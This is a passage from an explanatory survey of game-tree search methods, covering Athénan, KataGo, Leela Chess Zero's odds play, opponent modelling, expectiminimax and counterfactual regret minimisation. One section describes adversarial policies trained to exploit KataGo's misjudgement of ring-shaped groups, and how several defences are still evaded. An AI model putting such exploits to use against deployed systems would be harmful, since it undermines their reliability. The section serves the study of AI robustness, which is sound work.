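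In training, Athénan uses a variant called Descent, which follows each line to the end of the game before returning to the root. AlphaZero learns from the positions and final results of its games, whereas Athénan learns the minimax value of every position in its search trees and so gets far more examples from each game.

*Learning to Play Two-Player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge* (2020), which introduced Descent, reports that the program beat Polygames, Facebook's AlphaZero-style program, in three games at the 2020 Computer Olympiad. *Minimax Strikes Back* (Cohen-Solal and Cazenave, 2020) then reports 600 games per setting between Athénan and networks that Polygames had used in another tournament. Those networks had come first in two of these games and second in 8×8 Othello. Athénan won the following shares of the games.

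| Athénan's time per move | Breakthrough | Othello 8×8 | Othello 10×10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | 66% | 97% | 98% |
| 5 seconds | 46% | 94% | 79% |
| 15 seconds | 35% | 71% | 71% |

Athénan's networks trained with far less computation, using about a quarter of a graphics processor for 30 days, while the Polygames networks used 100 to 300 processors for five to seven days. But Athénan's lead shrank as both programs got more time to search, and in Breakthrough it disappeared.

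Cohen-Solal and Cazenave also tested how much exploration helps by running Polygames with the UCT rule in Hex. The version with no exploration bonus won 52% to 73% of its games against versions that had one. Searching neglected replies evidently took more time than it was worth against an opponent with the same network.

In *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games*, Cohen-Solal compared search methods on 22 games with ten seconds per move. A form of unbounded minimax that plays the most often selected move, as Monte Carlo search does, had the best average and came first in 17 games. Cohen-Solal left out AlphaZero's search, which needs priors, and took every evaluation function from Athénan's training. The comparison therefore shows only which of the tested methods works best with Athénan's evaluations.

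*The 2025 Computer Olympiad* (Cohen-Solal and Cazenave, 2026) reports nine gold medals for Athénan that year, bringing its total since 2020 to 57. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave also organised the event, at the request of its new president. Eight of the nine medals came from contests with only two entrants. MiniZero, an AlphaZero-style program, lost to Athénan in eight games but finished ahead of it in Connect6 and Outer-Open Gomoku. The contests did not include chess or Go, so the results do not show how Athénan would do against Stockfish or KataGo. Nearly all the published evidence for Athénan comes from its own developers, although the tournament opponents were independent.

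The original version of unbounded minimax could get stuck and never find the best move. Suppose MAX can choose between a certain draw, worth 0, and a move that the program estimates at −0.3 but that really wins. The program keeps choosing the draw, where there is nothing left to search, so it never examines the winning move. Completion fixes this by marking positions whose exact value is known and directing the search to the others. Cohen-Solal (2026), in *Completeness of Unbounded Best-First Minimax and Descent Minimax*, proved that with completion both unbounded minimax and descent minimax find the exact minimax value of any finite game of this kind in finite time. Standard Monte Carlo tree search reaches that value only in the limit.

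Completion also helped in practice. The version with completion averaged 0.063 against the version without it over 22 games, where a win counts 1 and a loss −1. It gained 0.55 in Ataxx and 0.28 in 8×8 Othello but nothing in Hex. In chess, the finite time in the theorem is far too long to matter until few pieces are left, and the theorem does not cover how good a move is if the search stops early.

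### Adversaries that beat superhuman Go programs

Self-play tests a program only against opponents like itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) instead trained an adversary solely to beat one fixed version of KataGo. Its search was like AlphaZero's, except that it chose moves at KataGo's turns with KataGo's network instead of its own, so it modelled the opponent as KataGo rather than as a copy of itself.

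Go programmers measure search in visits, the number of times the program walks down its tree before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. An adversary trained to beat KataGo won more than 97% of its games against it at a superhuman setting, and 72% when KataGo used ten million visits. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Amateurs beat the adversary easily, but it won against KataGo by leading it into a type of position that KataGo misjudges, in which a large ring-shaped group of stones is in danger of capture. Human experts learned to use the same method without a computer's help, and it also worked against other leading Go programs.

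These results give a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. If the players take each colour equally often, perfect play guarantees an average score of at least 0, whichever colour the rules favour. KataGo lost 97% of the games, for an average score of −0.94, so its exploitability at that setting is at least 0.94 out of a possible 1.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was the set of hand-made examples of the dangerous positions that KataGo's developer had already added to its training. The second was nine rounds in which an adversary and KataGo took turns training against each other. The third was a new Go program built around a transformer, a different type of neural network. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program. The results below are for 65,536 visits per move.

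| Defence | Win rate of a new adversary |
|---|---|
| Hand-made examples (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer network | 78% |

The defended versions of KataGo almost always beat the adversaries they had trained against, and more search often helped. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that one adversary's win rate against KataGo's December 2023 network fell from 65% at 4,096 visits to 27% at 65,536. But a small variation on the known attack usually got past a defence. KataGo's developer pointed out, in a comment on the summary's LessWrong version, that two attacks that looked new were still attacks on ring-shaped groups.

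The transformer had the same weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. In self-play the opponent is a copy with the same blind spot and seldom punishes the mistake, so training does little to correct it. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents and finding ways to generate attacks with less computation. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

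The newest network in those tests dates from May 2024, and later evidence is informal. According to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report, the Go champion Ke Jie remarked in an August 2026 livestream that people can now beat the strongest programs by playing deliberately confused moves, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. In ordinary play, the top human players still need a head start. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), another Chinese report, says that the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in July with a two-stone advantage and a cautious, conventional style. If Ke is right, the gap between KataGo's typical play and its worst play is still very large.

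### Why the guarantee does not carry over

A learned evaluation function would nearly preserve the minimax guarantee if its errors were small everywhere. If no estimate is wrong by more than *e*, the value at the root is also wrong by at most *e*, because taking a maximum or minimum cannot increase the largest error. The chosen move then gives up at most 2*e*. In a game without draws, if every estimate had the correct sign, a program could play perfectly by looking one ply ahead, as in Nim.

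Training reduces a network's average error over the positions that arise in self-play, but it does not control the largest error, and an opponent with a different aim can steer the game to other positions. A network that misjudges one position in a million looks almost perfect on average, but it loses every game in which the opponent can force that position.

A full minimax search checks every legal reply, but in self-play a copy of the program has to find the worst one, and the copy makes the same errors as the original. Stockfish and Athénan compute true minima within their search trees, but the same problem arises where the search stops.

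### Looking ahead without a tree

A strong network can also choose moves without search, by playing the move with the highest prior. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo's network plays this way about as well as one of Europe's hundred best players. It might rely only on recognising patterns, or its internal calculations might include later moves.

Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found signs that Leela Chess Zero's network represents later moves. They ran the network without search on puzzles with one clearly best line. They then replaced its internal activity for one square at a time with the activity from a slightly altered position, and measured how much this reduced the probability of the correct move. The effect was often unusually large for the square to which the player would move two plies later. A simple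 program trained to read that later move from the network's internal activity was right 92% of the time.

A player's second move in a tactical puzzle usually makes sense only after a particular reply, so the network's calculation must reflect that reply in some form. In 2025 Diogo Cruz extended the experiments and found information in the network about positions up to seven moves ahead, and evidence that it considers more than one line. How far it looked ahead varied greatly between positions.

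The replacement experiments are stronger evidence than the 92% figure because they show that the network uses the information as well as containing it. However, each puzzle had a single forcing line, in which the opponent has few reasonable replies. Neither study shows that the network compares all of MIN's replies and takes the lowest value, and a network that follows only a few likely lines can miss the reply that refutes its move.

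## When is it better to expect mistakes from the opponent?

In the nine-leaf tree, MAX should prefer B to the minimax move A if MIN finds the strongest reply less than about 82% of the time and otherwise picks evenly between the other two. B scores 1 point less than A if MIN finds the strongest reply, but an average of 4.5 points more if it doesn't.

To make this comparison in a larger tree, a program needs an opponent model that gives every reply *m* a probability Pr(*m*). Where MIN moves, the program replaces the minimum with an average over the replies:

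V(*s*) = sum over *m* of Pr(*m*) × V(position after *m*).

MAX still chooses the move with the highest value. Working back from the leaves then gives the best response to the modelled opponent. If the model always gives the strongest reply a probability of 1, the result is minimax. The main difficulty is finding the right probabilities.

### Ranking the replies

Slagle and Dixon proposed adjusting minimax for a fallible opponent as early as 1970, according to *Nosce Hostem*, Donkers's (2003) doctoral thesis on opponent models. Their method adds a bonus to positions where MAX has several good moves and subtracts one where MIN does. In two-ply searches of kalah, it beat minimax by an average of 0.21 stones per game. The bonus was worth much less than extra depth, since a minimax program that searched one ply deeper than its opponent won by 1.61 stones.

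Reibman and Ballard modelled the opponent's mistakes directly in *Non-Minimax Search Strategies for Use Against Fallible Opponents* (1983). Their program ranks MIN's replies from strongest to weakest and makes the probability of the reply at rank *r* proportional to (1 − *k*)^(*r* − 1), where *k* measures the opponent's strength. An opponent with *k* = 1 always finds the strongest reply, and one with *k* near 0 plays almost at random. With three replies and *k* = 0.5, the probabilities are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. In the nine-leaf tree, these probabilities make A worth 3.57 and B worth 5. Reibman and Ballard found that in some situations their strategy helped at least as much as an extra ply of search.

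Donkers points out two flaws in this model. It gives the strongest reply the same probability whether that reply is an obvious recapture or a deeply hidden defence. It also ranks MIN's replies by values that already include MIN's later mistakes. The modelled opponent therefore takes its own future blunders into account when it chooses a move, but makes them anyway.

In the early 1990s Peter Jansen studied a program that has the exact result of every position and defends with a king and rook against a human with a king and queen. The human can force a win, but people find this difficult. One of Jansen's methods considers only optimal moves and picks the one that leaves the human with the smallest share of optimal replies. The program loses no sooner this way, even if the human plays perfectly. Another method also allows moves that lose slightly faster if the human is likely to make a mistake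 after them. Jansen calculated that this speculation helps only if the program predicts mistakes accurately enough and the opponent makes neither too few nor too many.

### Using the opponent's evaluation function

In 1993, groups in Haifa and Maastricht independently developed opponent-model search. It assumes that MIN searches by minimax but with its own evaluation function, which MAX knows. The program uses MIN's function to predict MIN's reply, then scores that reply with MAX's function.

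For example, suppose MAX has one move worth 7 and another that allows two replies.

| | MAX's score | MIN's score |
|---|---|---|
| First reply | 8 | 6 |
| Second reply | 6 | 7 |

Both scores are from MAX's point of view, so MIN wants a low number. Minimax values the second move at 6 and rejects it. Opponent-model search predicts that MIN will choose the first reply, so it values the move at 8 and plays it. The Maastricht group, Iida and colleagues, called the difference between 8 and 7 the possible gain and the difference between 7 and 6 the risk, which is what MAX loses if MIN evaluates positions as MAX does.

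The calculation of risk assumes that MAX's scores are correct. Opponent-model search never values a position below its minimax value, and values it higher only where it expects MIN to choose a reply that MAX considers a mistake. Donkers notes that the word "error" is justified only if MAX knows the true values. If MIN is right about that reply, MAX has moved into a worse position than its scores indicate. Searching for moves where the two players' evaluation functions disagree will tend to find positions that MAX overrates as well as positions that MIN misjudges.

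*Incorporating Opponent Models into Adversary Search* (Carmel and Markovitch, 1996) extends the idea to opponents who have opponent models themselves. In its algorithm, M*, MAX's model of MIN can include MIN's model of MAX, which can include another model of MIN, and so on. M* is the same as minimax when MAX has no model of MIN, and the same as opponent-model search when there is one level of modelling.

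These methods all lose some or all of the benefit of pruning. Alpha-beta skips the two 9s under B, but a program that expects mistakes has to read them, since they are the reason to play B. Carmel and Markovitch showed that pruning is impossible in general for M*, but possible when the two players' evaluation functions meet a certain condition. A program with an opponent model therefore usually searches less deeply than a minimax program given the same time.

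*Probabilistic Opponent-Model Search*, by Donkers, Uiterwijk and van den Herik, allowed for uncertainty about the opponent by assigning a probability to each of several possible opponents. Even so, Donkers's thesis concluded that the applicability of opponent-model search was "clearly less than expected previously".

Meanwhile, chess programs used a much simpler opponent model, the contempt factor, which changes the score of a draw according to the opponent's strength. If a program scores a draw at −0.3 pawns against a weaker player, it will play on in a position it rates at −0.2 instead of repeating moves. Against a stronger player, it can score a draw above zero and accept one even when slightly ahead.

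### Odds chess

In odds chess, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. A program that starts without its queen is almost certainly lost against perfect play, so a full minimax search would give every move the same score. The program can win only if its opponent makes mistakes, so it has to choose moves that make mistakes likely.

Leela Chess Zero is the strongest program at this form of chess. Its network estimates the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, and in 2023 the project added a new kind of contempt that adjusts these estimates for the players' ratings (Lc0, 2023). For a game in which Leela starts without a knight, the suggested settings treat it as a 2,700-rated player with a 250-point rating advantage.

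This adjustment changes how the search scores positions but not the network's priors. The modelled opponent therefore still finds tactics that a real opponent of that rating would miss. The network had also learned from games that began with all the pieces. According to Lc0's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), the network played worse the more pieces were missing, and it sometimes evaluated positions as if a missing bishop were still on the board.

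The developers therefore trained new networks on odds games against imitators, programs such as Maia that learn from human games to predict the move a person would play. In these training games, a Leela network always plays the side without the piece, and an imitator plays the other. The new network thus learns priors for its own moves on one side and for a human's moves on the other. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the programs on Lichess, writes in the 2025 forum thread *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that training each new network took 100,000 to 500,000 games.

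Training of this kind also affects the evaluation function, which matters because many mistakes happen after the search stops. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) gives an example from a tiny version of Battleships, in which each player hides a one-square ship on a board of four squares. The opponent always shoots at the top-left square last, so a player who moves first and hides the ship there always wins. An earlier method modelled this habit within its search but assumed perfect play afterwards. When it looked one or two opposing moves ahead, it scored 0.25 on average (a win counts 1 and a loss −1), no better than it would against a perfect opponent. It found the winning square only when it looked three opposing moves ahead. The new method also simulates the habit beyond the search limit, and it wins every time at any depth.

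### Search-contempt

Even with these networks, Leela played odds games worse if it searched for too long. A long enough search with PUCT, the selection rule that AlphaZero also uses, finds the refutation of every trick, so Leela stops setting traps that a human would probably fall into.

Joshi solved this in 2025 with search-contempt, which treats the two sides differently.

1. Where the program itself is to move, it uses PUCT throughout.
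2. Where the opponent is to move, it uses PUCT until it has visited the position a fixed number of times.
3. It then freezes the share of visits that each reply has received, and from then on picks replies at random in those proportions.

Suppose the limit is 100 visits, and by then the search has tried three replies 70, 25 and 5 times. The first two are worth +1 to the program, and the third is a refutation worth −1. PUCT would then choose the refutation almost every time, and the average would fall towards −1. Search-contempt freezes the shares, so it keeps choosing the refutation 5% of the time and the average stays at about 0.9. The frozen shares describe an opponent who searches only briefly, while the program still uses the full search for its own moves.

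Joshi compared the two methods in games where the program started without its queen and played one fixed opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Wins with PUCT | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Raising the search from 800 to 20,000 positions made ordinary search worse and search-contempt much better. Search-contempt holds the opponent's mistakes constant, so the extra search went into finding better ways to exploit them. Joshi reports that the change also added about 150 rating points against people online.

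The frozen opponent can be too weak. Another developer explains in Kaufman's thread that a low limit led to blunders, so newer versions split the search between ordinary PUCT and the frozen replies, and the frozen share grows as the search continues. The search still eventually finds the refutations of its own tricks. The same developer suggests letting the human-like network run a separate search at each of its turns, as the adversary that beat KataGo did with KataGo's network.

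### Results against strong players

Before these networks, the best result by any program against grandmasters at knight odds was 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses, by Komodo Dragon over three matches. Marcogio9 (2024) reports in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* that Leela's first specialised network won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman in an unofficial match at the same odds. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that in 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, lost to Leela at knight and rook odds, and drew a match at queen odds in which both sides had very little time.

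Leela's most demanding test was at the Jerusalem chess club on 29 November 2025. Lc0's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes 31 games in which Leela started without a rook. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. The human players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move and could win prize money, while Leela played at blitz speed on a home computer, with up to 12 games running at once. The players' average rating was 2,166, roughly that of a strong club player, and the highest was 2,463. Leela's results correspond to a rating of 2,321. That may be an underestimate, because most of the players were between 12 and 23 years old and young players often improve faster than their ratings.

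Lc0's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to beat Leela over 30 consecutive games when Leela gave up its queen for a knight. With three minutes a side and no added time, Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games. The organisers then added one second per move. After over 400 more games, Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2,700, won the prize with a total score of 20–14. Nobody else managed an even score at that speed.

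| Program | Missing piece | Human's time | Opponent | Score (program–human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Komodo Dragon | Knight | 15 min + 10 s per move | Grandmasters | 7–14 |
| Leela, 2024 | Knight | 15 min + 10 s | Lenderman | 15–3 |
| Leela, 2025 | Knight | Blitz | Nakamura | 14–2 |
| Leela, 2025 | Rook | 3 min + 2 s | Nakamura | 9.5–4.5 |
| Leela, 2025 | Rook | 90 min + 30 s | Jerusalem players | 22–9 |
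| Leela, 2026 | Queen for a knight | 3 min + 1 s | Xiong | 14–20 |

Leela's advantage depends heavily on its opponents having little time. In rook-odds blitz against grandmasters from the world's top 50, it performed at about 2,909, nearly 600 points above its Jerusalem result. Kaufman expects its queen-for-knight results to "decay noticeably with each added minute". For the next challenge, in which Leela starts without either knight, the organisers went back to three minutes with no added time, after a strong player convincingly beat the program in practice games with the extra second. They estimate that in games as long as those in Jerusalem, Leela would be evenly matched with a player rated about 2,400 at rook odds and about 2,600 at knight odds.

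Nearly all these figures come from people who work on Leela, although the games are public on Lichess. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an outside analysis of online games, suggests that the ordinary Lichess results overstate the program's strength, because people who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, and many copy Leela's fast pace when they don't need to. The Jerusalem event avoids much of this problem, because the players had money at stake and each played a fixed number of games.

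The Jerusalem games also show the drawback of using one opponent model for everyone. Leela performed at a level of 2,417 against the titled players, which was better than its performance against the whole field. Kaufman's team explains that Leela is set up for an opponent strong enough to score 50%, so it often repeats moves for a draw when the opening goes badly. This gives up winning chances against weaker players, who would probably have made mistakes later.

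### What a best response risks

If a player chooses the best move against a model of the opponent, the only guaranteed result is the worst outcome that move allows. Joshi gives an example from a game that Leela played against itself, with the opponent's replies frozen after only five visits. Leela could have kept the game level with a rook move, but it chose a pawn advance because the network scored the resulting position at 0.004, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. A longer search scored that position at −0.82, and an opponent who looks far enough ahead wins it.

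A model can also be wrong because it cannot represent the opponent's strategy. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, analyses a common method that draws a few candidate strategies at random in advance and weights them by how well they fit the opponent's play. In one example, the method has three candidates, and the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors equally often. After enough rounds, the method puts all its weight on the candidate that plays rock 20% of the time and paper and scissors 40% each. The best response to that candidate is always to play scissors. This gains nothing against the actual opponent, who cannot be exploited, and it loses every round to anyone who notices and switches to rock. Counting how often the opponent plays each option would solve the problem here, but most chess positions never recur, so a chess program has to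 generalise from other positions.

MAX can limit the damage by assuming that the model might be wrong. In a restricted Nash response, MAX assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability *w* and otherwise knows MAX's plan and replies as strongly as possible. Suppose the model is that MIN replies at random in the nine-leaf tree. A is then worth 4*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 + *w*, and B is worth 6.67*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 4.67*w*. B is better when *w* is above 3/11, so MAX should play B if it is more than about 27% sure of the model.

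Milec and colleagues use noughts and crosses to separate deviations that carry a risk from those that don't. Suppose a player believes that an opponent answers a corner opening badly. Opening in the corner still guarantees a draw, so the player should do it however little they trust that belief. Now suppose that the opponent has opened in the centre, and the player expects a blunder if they reply on an edge. Against perfect play, an edge reply loses and a corner reply draws. If the edge reply wins with probability *w* and otherwise loses, it is worth *w* − (1 − *w*), which is better than a draw only if *w* is above one half.

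### Safe exploitation

When the same two players repeat a game many times, a player can risk points gained in earlier games. Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm developed this approach in 2015. Suppose MAX plays A in the nine-leaf tree and MIN mistakenly allows 5 points, 2 more than the minimax value of 3. B guarantees 2 points, 1 less than A, so MAX can play B in the next two games and still be sure of at least 5 + 2 + 2 = 9 points, the minimax total for three games.

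Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Best of Both Worlds*, proved a stronger result for repeated games that treat both players alike, such as rock, paper, scissors. A player who always uses the minimax strategy never loses on average, but may win nothing even from a very bad opponent. A standard learning algorithm, which gradually shifts towards whatever has worked best, wins an amount proportional to the number of rounds *T* against an opponent with a fixed weakness, but can lose an amount proportional to √*T* while it learns. Müller and colleagues designed an algorithm that does almost as well as the standard one against a weak opponent, but whose expected loss stays within a small constant however long the match lasts.

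In each round, the algorithm follows the learner with a small probability and the minimax strategy otherwise. If it estimates that some other strategy would have outperformed minimax by a wide enough margin, it doubles the learner's probability and restarts the learning.

The doubling keeps the total risk small. A lost round counts as a loss of 1 point, a draw as half a point and a win as zero. In the first phase, the learner's probability is so low that the player can fall at most 1 point behind minimax. The rule for ending the phase ensures that the player is at least 1 point ahead when it ends. The second phase risks 2 points and ends with a gain of at least 2, the third risks 4, and so on. Even if the third phase goes as badly as possible, the player is at most 4 − (1 + 2) = 1 point behind overall. The proof applies this reasoning to estimated losses, which equal the real ones on average.

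The guarantee requires a minimax strategy that uses every option with at least some probability δ. Otherwise the algorithm can be safe by using only the options in the minimax strategy, but it will miss any weakness that only other options could exploit. Müller and colleagues also proved that if any algorithm of this kind loses at most a constant, it must fall short of the best fixed strategy against some opponents by an amount that grows at least in proportion to √(*T*/δ).

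Safety makes the algorithm slow to exploit an opponent's mistakes. In rock, paper, scissors against someone who always plays rock, the settings in the proof make each phase of a 10,000-round match last about 1,800 rounds. By the end, the learner would still be making only about 7% of the choices. In a match of a million rounds, the learner would be making all of the choices after about 230,000 rounds.

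Müller and colleagues tested the new algorithm, in a version for games with several moves, on Kuhn poker, a simplified poker with three cards. Each match lasted 1,000 rounds. One opponent played the minimax strategy except that it always bluffed with the lowest card. The minimax strategy won nothing from this opponent. The new algorithm played cautiously at first, then began to win about as quickly as the learner, without the learner's early losses. It started winning much sooner than the settings in the proof would allow, so the tests presumably used less cautious settings. A single game of chess doesn't have many rounds in which to learn about the opponent, so Leela needs a model of human mistakes before the game starts.

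## What changes when moves are random, simultaneous or hidden?

A program that allows for mistakes by its opponent averages over the opponent's possible replies. It averages over the possible outcomes in the same way when dice or shuffled cards decide part of the game.

### Chance

In backgammon the players roll dice before each move, so the game tree needs chance nodes, where neither MAX nor MIN chooses. Expectiminimax, which Donald Michie proposed in 1966, gives a chance node the average value of its children, weighted by their probabilities, and takes maxima and minima at the other nodes. The rules fix the probabilities, so the program does not have to estimate them as it would with an opponent model. The resulting value is guaranteed only on average, so a perfect backgammon player still loses some games to a beginner who rolls well.

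If each reply in the nine-leaf tree is equally likely, MAX should play B, which has an average score of 6.67. Changing the 2 under B to −10 and the 1 under C to −11 keeps the nine scores in the same order, because these were already the two lowest.

| MAX plays | Scores | Lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 5, 4 | 3 | 4 |
| B | −10, 9, 9 | −10 | 2.67 |
| C | −11, 4, 8 | −11 | 0.33 |

Minimax still plays A, but the averaging program switches from B to A. Minimax depends only on which of two scores is higher, whereas an average also depends on how far apart they are. A chess program can therefore use any evaluation function that ranks positions correctly. A backgammon program needs scores in proportion to what the positions are worth, such as the probability of winning. Doubling every score or adding 5 to each doesn't change its move, but cubing them can, even though it preserves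 their order.

Chance also makes the tree much wider. Two dice can produce 21 different rolls, so if each roll allows about 20 moves, every ply multiplies the work by about 420, compared with about 30 in chess.

Pruning helps less in games with dice than in chess, because one strong reply can be enough to reject a move, while one bad roll does not determine the average over all rolls. Bruce Ballard showed in 1983 that a program can still prune if it knows the lowest and highest possible scores. *Monte Carlo \*-Minimax Search* (Lanctot, Saffidine and colleagues, 2013) adapts one of his examples. Scores run from −10 to 10, MAX can already get 4 elsewhere, and the program is examining a move with three equally likely outcomes. The first is worth 2. The average could still be as high as (2 + 10 + 10)/3, or about 7.3, so the program examines the second. If that is worth 0 or less, the average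 cannot exceed (2 + 0 + 10)/3 = 4, and the program skips the third. A stronger version of the method first tries a single reply after each roll. Where MIN moves next, that reply puts an upper limit on the outcome's value, and a few such limits may be enough to reject the move.

Some games have too many outcomes even for this. The program can instead search a random sample of them and average the results. Lanctot and colleagues proved that the sample needed for a given accuracy does not depend on how many positions the game has. Still, for a two-ply search with 20 moves per position and scores between −1 and 1, their formula requires about 5,500 samples at every chance node to be 95% sure of an error no larger than 0.2. Much smaller samples worked in practice. In tests on three dice games and the auction game Ra, the sampling programs consistently beat versions that searched every outcome,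 given the same time.

### Simultaneous moves

Suppose MAX wins a point in matching pennies if the coins match and loses one if they differ. Whoever moves second can always win, so a minimax search gives the game a value of −1 if MAX moves first and +1 if MIN does. Neither value is correct when both players move simultaneously.

MAX can avoid the certain loss by choosing at random. If MAX shows heads with probability *p*, the average score is 2*p* − 1 when MIN shows heads and 1 − 2*p* when MIN shows tails. The lower of the two is highest at *p* = ½, where both are 0. MIN can hold MAX to 0 in the same way, so the value of the game is 0. Knowing that MAX will toss a coin does not help MIN, because MIN cannot know how the coin will land.

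Von Neumann's minimax theorem says that every table game with finitely many choices has a value in this sense. Let *x* be MAX's probabilities for the rows, *y* MIN's probabilities for the columns, and V(*x*, *y*) the average score that results. Then

max over *x* of (min over *y* of V(*x*, *y*)) = min over *y* of (max over *x* of V(*x*, *y*)).

On the left MAX announces a mixed strategy and MIN replies, and on the right MIN announces first, but the value of the game is the same in either order.

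In some simultaneous games, neither side needs to randomise. In the Battle of the Bismarck Sea, searching in the north guaranteed Kenney at least two days of bombing, and sailing north limited the Japanese to at most two days of it. Because these guarantees match, neither side could gain by randomising.

Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, use a lopsided version of matching pennies. MAX scores 1 for a match on heads, 2 for a match on tails and 0 for a mismatch. If MAX shows heads with probability *p*, MAX's average score is *p* when MIN shows heads and 2(1 − *p*) when MIN shows tails. Both averages are ⅔ at *p* = ⅔, and any other *p* makes one of them lower. MAX therefore shows tails, the more valuable side, only a third of the time, because MIN has good reason to avoid it. MIN's best mix is also two-thirds heads, which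 limits MAX to an average of ⅔ whichever side MAX shows.

For a game with several rounds of simultaneous moves, a program can still use backward induction, but it solves a table of this kind at each position instead of taking a maximum or minimum. Each entry is the value of the position that follows that pair of moves, so the program solves the tables from the last round back to the first. Suppose that in an earlier round a match on heads leads to the lopsided game, a match on tails pays 2 at once, and a mismatch ends the game with nothing. The entry for two heads is then ⅔ instead of 1, so MAX has to equalise ⅔*p* and 2(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = ¾ and a value of ½.

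Larger tables need linear programming, a standard technique for finding the best solution under linear conditions. It finds the probabilities that make a number *v* as large as possible while ensuring that the mix averages at least *v* against each of MIN's choices. As at chance nodes, the size of the scores matters as well as their order.

### A coin that only one player sees

The program can still start its search from the current position when moves are random or simultaneous, but not when information is hidden. Brown and Sandholm (2017) explain why with a small game in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*. A fair coin is tossed, and only one player, the owner, sees how it lands. The owner can sell the coin, gaining 0.5 on average if it shows heads and losing 0.5 if it shows tails. Otherwise the owner plays on, and the second player guesses heads or tails.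 The owner loses 1 if the guess is correct and gains 1 if it is wrong. The game is zero-sum, so the guesser wants the owner's score to be low.

A player guessing a hidden coin cannot tell whether it shows heads or tails. Positions that the player to move cannot tell apart form an information set, and a strategy must choose each move with the same probability at all of them. Solving the two positions separately doesn't help, because the solution is to guess heads in one and tails in the other, and the guesser doesn't know which position they are in.

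| Chance of guessing heads | Owner's best choice with heads | Owner's best choice with tails | Owner's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Sell, 0.5 | Play on, 1 | 0.75 |
| 50% | Sell, 0.5 | Play on, 0 | 0.25 |
| 25% | Either, 0.5 | Either, −0.5 | 0 |
| 0% | Play on, 1 | Sell, −0.5 | 0.25 |

The guesser should guess heads 25% of the time. No guessing strategy can hold the owner's average payoff below 0, because the owner can average 0 by always selling.

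If the sale prices are swapped, so that tails sells for 0.5 and heads costs 0.5 to get rid of, the same reasoning shows that the guesser should guess heads 75% of the time, even though the coin and the stakes of the guess are unchanged. The owner can no longer sell by the time the guesser moves, but the sale prices still determine the right guess because they set what the owner gives up by playing on. With the original prices, an owner with heads can get 0.5 by selling, so the guesser can let playing on be worth that much. An owner with tails loses 0.5 by selling and will play on if that offers anything better, so the guesser has to guess tails often enough to make playing on no better than selling.

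In chess, the value of a position depends only on what can happen from there. The guesser's position has no value or best move independent of the rest of the game, so minimax has nothing to pass up the tree.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

One way round the problem is to solve the whole game at once. In 2007, *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, by Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, introduced counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which does this by repeated play. A player's regret for an option is how much more they would have scored by always choosing it than by playing as they did.

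1. Both players start by mixing evenly at every information set.
2. For each option at an information set, the program works out the average score against the opponent's current strategy, and subtracts what the player's current mix scores there. It weights each hidden position by the probability that chance and the opponent would lead to it if the player were trying to get there. This "if" is what makes the regret counterfactual.
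3. It adds the difference to a running total for that option.
4. In the next round, the player chooses options in proportion to their totals, ignoring any that are negative. If no total is positive, the player mixes evenly.
5. After many rounds, the program returns each player's average strategy over all of them.

The first six rounds of the coin game, with the original prices, go like this.

| Round | Owner sells heads | Owner sells tails | Guesser guesses heads |
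|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 6 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

In round 1 the guesser guesses heads and tails equally often, so playing on is worth 0 with either coin. Selling would have been better with heads and worse with tails, so in round 2 the owner sells heads and plays on with tails. Every coin that reaches the guesser is now tails, so in round 3 the guesser starts guessing tails every time. The owner begins to regret both choices and has reversed them by round 6. The two strategies keep changing in response to each other and may never settle, but their averages do. The guesser's average approaches guessing heads 25% of the time.

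The players' average strategies approach optimal play as their average regret shrinks. Suppose that after many rounds neither player has an average regret above ε, and that MAX's average score was *s*. No fixed strategy would have earned MAX more than *s* + ε against MIN's past play, so MIN's average strategy holds MAX to at most *s* + ε. Likewise, MAX's average strategy guarantees at least *s* − ε. The two guarantees differ by at most 2ε, so they meet as ε shrinks to zero. For a table game, this argument also proves von Neumann's theorem.

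Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's overall regret is no more than the sum of the positive regrets at each information set. The program can therefore reduce the regret at each information set separately, without listing complete strategies. In the worst case, the average regret falls in proportion to 1/√*T* after *T* rounds, so halving it can take four times as many rounds.
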